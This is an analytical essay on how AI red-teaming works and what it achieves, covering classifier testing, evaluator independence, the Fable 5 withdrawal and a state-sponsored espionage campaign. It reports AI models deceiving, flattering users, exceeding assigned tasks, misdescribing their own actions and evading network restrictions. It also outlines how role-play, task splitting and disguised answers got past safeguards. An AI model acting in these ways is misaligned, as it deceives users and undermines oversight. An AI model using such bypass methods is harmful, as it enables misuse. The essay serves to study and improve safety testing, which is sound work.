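Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, and Accenture seems not to meet that standard. A large consultancy can supply many more people than a non-profit, but it also has more to lose by offending a business partner.

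METR has much better terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

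Anthropic compares this arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team that small can still investigate a few questions well, as long as nobody presents its work as a check on the whole company. The comparison also fails because Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to the researchers, whereas a bank can't end its own supervision.

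A right to publish is less useful if the company removes the important parts. In a separate study published in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He said revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

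Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel able to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who believe the two may keep quiet about problems evaluators need to know about.

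### Knowing more or speaking freely

Testers who know more about a model are usually less free to publish what they find. An in-house tester can study an unfinished model, read its training records and ask the engineers why a safeguard failed, but needs the company's permission to publish. An uninvited researcher can publish without permission, but sees only what customers see and may think a flaw is a serious danger when another safeguard would catch it.

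Anthropic's terms suggest that companies could choose to reduce this trade-off. METR has both the widest access and the most freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Anthropic trusts six outsiders with its internal systems, so it could presumably let a reviewer with much less access publish a short account of one test.

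The right balance between access and independence depends on the purpose of the test. To find and fix flaws, a developer should give testers as much access as it safely can, and it may matter little who pays them. If the developer wants to use the result as assurance, the testers' freedom to report bad news matters much more, because readers need to know they would have heard about a failure.

The bank could use its own fraud investigators to look for flaws and still give its regulator better evidence. It could let the outside firm choose its own attacks and report directly to the regulator, listing anything the bank wouldn't let it test. The firm still couldn't stop the launch, but the regulator would know if the bank had gone ahead against the firm's advice.

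## What happens to the findings?

Suppose the bank's testers report that its chatbot sometimes promises to refund overdraft fees, which the bank never does. Somebody has to triage the report by checking that the failure is real, judging how much harm it could do, and deciding who should deal with it. Some findings get no further. A company may reasonably leave a minor flaw alone, or it may send only an automated reply, as xAI did to Barton-Cooper.

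If the bank decides to act, it has several options.

| Response | What the bank would do | How it would retest |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow patch | Tell the chatbot never to promise overdraft refunds | Resend the messages that led to a promise |
| Retraining | Have the supplier train the model on many examples of declining to promise money | Ask new questions of the same kind, and check that ordinary answers haven't got worse |
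| New classifier | Screen every reply for promises of money | Write new attacks, and count the harmless replies it blocks |
| Limit on tools or access | Send all questions about refunds to staff | Try to get the chatbot to answer one anyway |
| Monitoring | Search live conversations for promises and contact the customers | Plant some promises and count how many the monitor catches |
| Delayed release | Keep the chatbot out of the app until promises are rare enough | Repeat the exercise on the repaired version |

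Whichever it chooses, the bank should keep the original messages as a regression test, a set of old failures to rerun after every update.

The narrow patch would probably stop the promises that the testers saw, but it might not stop the chatbot from making a similar promise to a customer who asks about a charge for using a card abroad. A defence against the whole class of failures has to address what they share, which is that the chatbot promises money it has no authority to give. Like the bank's filter for planted messages, this defence has to be tested with new attacks. It also has to be tested with a large set of harmless questions, because a broader defence is more likely to block innocent customers.

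Developers who let anyone download their models lose most of these options and can't patch copies they don't host. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users can remove a downloaded model's refusal training with few resources and switch off any classifiers around it.

### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of one cycle of testing, repair and retesting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One screens the user's request, and the other screens the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

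The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. A language model uses it to write training examples, which are then translated, reworded or disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. If testers find a new kind of attack, engineers can generate many examples of it and retrain the classifiers. The method was therefore meant from the start to defend against classes of attack.

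Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard.

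Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports did get adequate answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes the steps are independent, and a real attacker might find a missing step elsewhere, so Willison's objection has some force.

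The partial successes may also look more serious than they were. The automated grader counted how many expected details an answer contained, so testers could score well by drawing out very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues believe the testers mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the flaw, as with Microsoft's video product, was outside the model. A mistake in the surrounding software let a little more text through after the classifier had tried to stop it.

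The prototype was unusable because it blocked about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The clean result therefore concerned a product that hardly anyone would want.

### What Anthropic changed

A classifier scores each request or answer and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic reset the thresholds, greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, and made the training examples more varied. It also built the new classifiers from a smaller model so that they would need less computing power.

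Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Claude blocked 14 per cent of a set of synthetic jailbreaks without classifiers and more than 95 per cent with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 per cent more computing.

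These figures compare Claude with and without classifiers, not the classifiers before and after the repair, and they cover only one kind of weapon. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, the resulting version wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, still far below the prototype's 44 per cent. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the testers' old queries, but the testers had not written those attacks with the new version in mind.

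Anthropic then opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

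The public broke the system with about as much effort as invited testers had spent on the prototype without breaking it. The systems and the questions were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a clean result on a strict prototype provides little evidence about the milder version that people will use.

Anthropic says the public test made attacks easier in two ways. A grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them when it found a weakness and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. These are fair points, though a real attacker would have more than a week.

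### Redesigning the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did after further testing exposed two classes of attack that the old design handled badly. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request among harmless material. In the other, the model disguised its answer. Both exploited the fact that one classifier read only the request and the other only the answer.

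Anthropic replaced the two old classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. Training the old ones on every disguise the testers had used would not have stopped someone from inventing another. The new classifier needed about 50 per cent more compute to run, so the researchers put a less demanding one in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final system, the first check reads the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has to produce that activity anyway. Only about 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to the more demanding classifier.

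Human testers attacked each version. The researchers called a flaw high-risk if one attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
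| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence that the last system is nearly four times as hard to break as the first is weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Attempts by the same person also aren't independent, which makes a lucky result more likely. There is better evidence that the redesign helped, because the three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through, and the classifiers were guarding different Claude models.

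The saving in computing is much clearer, as the final system uses about a twenty-ninth as much as the old design. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but that earlier figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a different system in a small sample. They measured the old design's rate at 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

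Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, but no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Testers in the paid programme had also found no such attack on the two-stage version, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system may also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed.

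Anthropic also turned old findings into a reusable test. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all from testers whose attacks had never been used as training data. This precaution is sensible because a classifier trained on one person's attacks may recognise that person's habits without being any better at stopping other people's attacks.

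### Does fixing flaws make attacks more expensive?

Disguising a question to get past a classifier can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, and it scored 74.2 per cent. When they disguised the questions using two methods that attackers use, it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent. An attacker who has to rely on such methods may get wrong instructions and not realise it. The difference between the two disguises also suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

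The UK's AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took an expert ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

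That description is too generous, because the comparison covers two systems and one kind of misuse, and the expert's task was different each time. The expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so ten minutes was roughly the time needed to find and apply it. The second system required a new attack. If the first developer had blocked that one public method, breaking its system might have taken much longer, even if the rest of its safeguards were just as weak. Still, forcing an expert to invent an attack is a real gain, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

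AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It doesn't separate the effect of red-teaming from the effects of other measures. It has evidence against one rival explanation, that models become harder to trick simply by becoming more capable. In data from Gray Swan's first agent contest, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

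Developers have also improved unevenly. Xander Davies, who works on AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that recent models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. AISI had broken every system it had tested, and Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the time an expert needs to break a model will be a less reliable measure of how hard it is for everyone else.

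AISI's later tests of cyber safeguards show how hard it is to confirm that a flaw has been fixed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The public therefore had no independent confirmation that the repair had succeeded.

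Something similar happened with GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company whose blog summarises OpenAI's system card, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI fixed the particular attacks without anyone being confident that it had blocked that whole class of attack.

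### A warning that OpenAI overruled

After a safeguard is fixed, someone still has to decide whether the product is ready. OpenAI made the wrong decision in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the update's release, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI lists this hands-on testing separately from red-teaming, but the testers had the same task of noticing what the automated tests missed.

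OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no evaluation for it, so the company had only a vague impression to weigh against favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, which Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake of the episode. The mistake was worse because the numbers reflected whether users liked the update, which is a poor test for sycophancy when people often enjoy flattery. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks contributed to the problem.

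OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within about a week it had also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but all three fixes came after the public had received the model.

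Before this episode, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, not to block launches. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user data looked good.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task.

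According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or inaccurately described what it had done. These findings came from internal safety tests that covered more than red-teaming, and some of the failures did not require an attacker. Mint also says that a different model got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September.

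GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to give up on a difficult job. That persistence may be part of the same problem, because an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also go past a limit its user has set. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, so the finding may lead to retraining as well as a cancelled launch.

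OpenAI had both favourable and unfavourable findings about each model, and this time it acted on the unfavourable ones, probably in part because it had measured the problem. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. A manager can dismiss a vague concern much more easily than a drop in a score. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to stop a launch, though nothing published shows that this promise was decisive.

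Circumstances had changed too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI had just paused some work on its most capable models. It probably also had less to lose by cancelling, since customers already had GPT-6 Astra. A harder test of OpenAI's process would be whether it cancels a model it badly needs when there has been no recent incident.

### Was the bar fixed beforehand?

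Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that OpenAI had a standard. The press reports don't say what the standard was or when the company set it, and Free Press Journal doesn't name the two evaluations. OpenAI may have had a written rule that a new model mustn't be more deceptive than the last, or its executives may have looked at the results and decided they were too poor. Either would have stopped this release, but only a written rule would make it harder to approve the next model with similar scores.

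The 2025 promise is somewhere in between. It listed the kinds of behaviour that could block a launch and allowed testers' impressions to count, but it set no threshold for deception.

Anthropic did set some limits in advance for its improved classifiers, but they were limits on refusals. Sharma and colleagues looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals in one set of ordinary conversations, with separate limits for two other sets. The block rate was whatever the classifiers could achieve within those limits. This is a reasonable way to build a usable product, but it doesn't establish how low the block rate could fall before Anthropic should hold back the model.

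Before its next test, the bank could write a rule to delay the launch if, for example, more than two of 200 newly written messages led to a false promise, or the new classifier blocked more than one harmless question in 100. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for the problem it caused. For problems nobody has thought to measure, the bank would also need someone with the authority to delay the launch because an experienced tester thinks something is wrong.

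## What did red-teaming achieve in the case of Claude Fable 5?

A rule written in advance would also help a company or government decide whether a model can stay on sale when someone finds a new flaw after launch. Anthropic and the US government had no agreed rule in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from every user three days after launching it.

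### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners who use it to protect important software. To offer Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that send requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tested how well its models could write programs that exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent.

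Before the launch on 9 June, several groups tried to get past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic based most of this testing on hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if a tester failed, it was probably because the safeguards had worked, not because the task was too hard for the model. The table draws on the system card and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

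| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| 10a Labs, an outside firm | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Nothing |
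| Trajectory Labs, an outside firm | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | One working Firefox exploit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours and that outside organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, though the UK institute had "made progress towards one". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that testing, including by the US government, totalled thousands of hours.

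The claim was specific, and Anthropic published results that counted against it. But most of the 1,000 hours came from the public bounty, which targeted Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Fable 5. This was a sensible way to let the public practise without giving them a more dangerous model. However, one part of the safeguards reads the model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train it separately for each model. A weakness in Fable 5's version might not have shown up on Opus 4.8.

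The UK institute's result was the most worrying, because its testers attacked the final safeguards and made progress within hours. They warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long this took, since they were still adapting their methods to longer tasks. They were still testing when the model went on sale. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand top experts for only "several days of continuous attack".

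### Three days on sale

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

A finding by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was harder to dismiss. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 when they found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models.

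Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events as less accidental. It says Amazon called officials to share its report, and at least five other companies also called officials.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no details of the threat. At about 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models, so Anthropic needed government approval before letting any foreign national use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

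Amazon's report probably wasn't the only reason for the controls. Anthropic had already fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A company on better terms with the government might have been able to fix the same flaw while its model stayed on sale.

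### How serious was the finding?

Officials treated the bypass as a national security threat because of the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

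Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it had produced. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic's classifiers block some of this work to make it less likely that a harmful request gets through.

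Comparing Fable 5 with other public models is the right way to measure the marginal risk of what Amazon's researchers got out of it. But the government could accept that comparison and still worry about what the same technique might produce next, because the underlying model was ten times as successful as Opus at writing Firefox exploits. If weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, those flaws were fairly easy to find, and finding them doesn't show whether the technique would also have led Fable 5 to harder ones. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its account gives no results for harder flaws.

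Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic didn't publish Amazon's report alongside its own account. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The government's case reached the public mainly through unnamed sources and Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg News obtained. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Much of the detailed public record therefore comes from Anthropic.

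Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, believes she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the report described legitimate defensive work and should never have triggered export controls. Her judgement deserves weight because she helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and nobody has published a second opinion from a government-chosen expert. She also signed an open letter from security professionals asking the government to lift the controls, though she says her colleagues hadn't read the report.

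### The repair and its price

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, then trained a new classifier to block the technique described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers it misses aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

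Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99 per cent figure is based on, or whether they included new variations on the technique. Like the bank's rerun of its old messages, the figure is good evidence that the reported problem is fixed, but weak evidence that similar problems are.

Anthropic's own findings also make it unclear how much safety the repair added. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus's own safeguards refuse, the user may get much the same help. The repair could still be useful if the technique would have worked on harder flaws, as the government had reason to fear. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine work, the repair's main benefit was that Anthropic could sell the model again.

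The drawback was that Fable 5 refused more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how many more. Fable 5's safeguards had been strict from the start. Anthropic said at launch that they passed requests to Opus in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that they blocked tasks as innocent as reading a blog post.

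Moussouris had warned that any repair would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says it did, because defenders spend their days debugging code and most will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can use foreign models or ones that anybody can download. Defenders probably did lose something, but nobody can compare that loss with the benefit without a figure for the extra refusals. By September, Anthropic had relaxed its policy and let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code.

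### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. After Fable 5's return, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

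| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak helps even experts do much more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many hacking tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill to mount an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores together set the level. Assessors can then raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the finding stays at level 0, however broad or easy the technique is.

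Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would rate at or near the bottom of the scale because much weaker models could do the same work. The government might have disputed the score for capability gain, but the two sides could have tested the gain together.

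Measuring each jailbreak against existing tools makes sense when deciding which to fix first. But a jailbreak's rating then falls when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though more people can now do harm. If every developer rated jailbreaks this way, the danger could grow without any jailbreak getting a high rating.

The discoverability score is zero if a trusted person keeps the technique secret. Scoring it this way is reasonable while the developer is working on a repair, but it has the drawback of giving companies another argument for the lasting non-disclosure agreements in their bug bounties.

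People also have to decide what to do about a jailbreak once it has a rating. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but a government would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model off the market.

### Why the clean result didn't settle the matter

Amazon's bypass didn't refute what Anthropic had claimed before the launch, because nobody has shown that Amazon's technique was a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI tried 1,500 mostly public attacks on Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak either.

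Pre-launch testing had also given some warning. The UK institute had got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic published this in the system card on launch day. Anyone who had read it had little reason to be surprised when Amazon's researchers managed something similar. Red-teaming had given a fairly accurate picture of the safeguards, which were hard to break completely but possible to get around in places.

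But nobody had agreed whether safeguards like that were good enough. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer can promise. Franco (2026) used automated attacks to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, and had three other models recheck every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the most heavily tested models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained attack. The study suggests that requiring safeguards nobody can bypass would rule out every leading model. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about universal cyber jailbreaks, because many of the goals had nothing to do with hacking.

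Anthropic made the same objection when it suspended Fable 5, and it was right to. However, some narrow jailbreaks would be bad enough to justify a suspension, such as one that let people reliably find serious flaws in banking software that no other tool could find. Before the launch, Anthropic had promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but the government couldn't tell from this promise what to expect after a narrower one.

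The two sides could have agreed before 9 June to let Fable 5 stay on sale unless a bypass enabled it to find flaws that no widely available model could find. Testers could then have tried Amazon's technique on a set of difficult flaws, run other models on the same set, and compared the results. In its draft, Anthropic now makes a similar distinction between flaw-finding it aims to block and flaw-finding it is willing to allow, but it published those details only after the model returned.

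## Does red-teaming reduce harm in the world?

To show that red-teaming reduces harm, a researcher would have to compare how much harm people suffer with and without it, all else being equal. Suppose 200 small banks license the same chatbot. The researcher picks 100 at random, pays to have the chatbot red-teamed and repaired at each, and after a year compares how much money customers in the two groups have lost through it. The random choice matters because banks that volunteered for testing would probably be careful in other ways too.

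Most of the evidence on red-teaming comes from contests, leaderboards and system cards, which don't make this comparison. They measure how easily a system fails, not how many people get hurt afterwards. Smaller comparisons are uncommon too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely including a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as a web search. Exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it.

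A controlled study would be feasible for common harms. If one customer in 10,000 lost money through their bank's chatbot each year, and red-teaming halved that rate, a study would need about 470,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher, because customers of the same bank are exposed to the same flaws. No such study could be large enough for something as rare as a biological attack.

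### Why prevented harm is hard to see

Harm prevented by a model's refusal is rarely recorded, because a swindler who gives up doesn't tell anyone and the developer rarely knows what would have followed. Harm that does happen is also poorly recorded. Bengio and colleagues say people have clearly used AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remains limited.

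Comparing harm across developers doesn't show whether red-teaming reduces it. A company that does a lot of red-teaming is also likely to have more filters, more staff investigating suspicious accounts, and more capable models, which attract more attackers. Any of these could explain a difference in harm. Counting published cases of misuse would make the comparison even less reliable, because a company that employs investigators will find more misuse than one that doesn't look.

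Trends over time can mislead in the same way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic was testing and rebuilding its safeguards during the same year, but the rise does not show that red-teaming makes misuse worse.

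The rise has better explanations. Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may account for part of it, and the models also became more capable. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score counts potential as well as actual damage, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more victims.

### An espionage campaign that got through

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people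 chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The safeguards did not detect the campaign at first. The attackers used role-play and gave Claude a series of tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic's staff had known about role-play attacks since 2022, but such attacks still worked three years later.

Anthropic ended the campaign after its monitoring eventually detected the attackers' sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers. A red team might have prompted this kind of improvement, but in this case an attack with real victims did.

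Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. These errors probably limited the damage, but they weren't the result of any safeguard. The small number of confirmed intrusions therefore doesn't prove that safeguards work or that safety testing succeeded.

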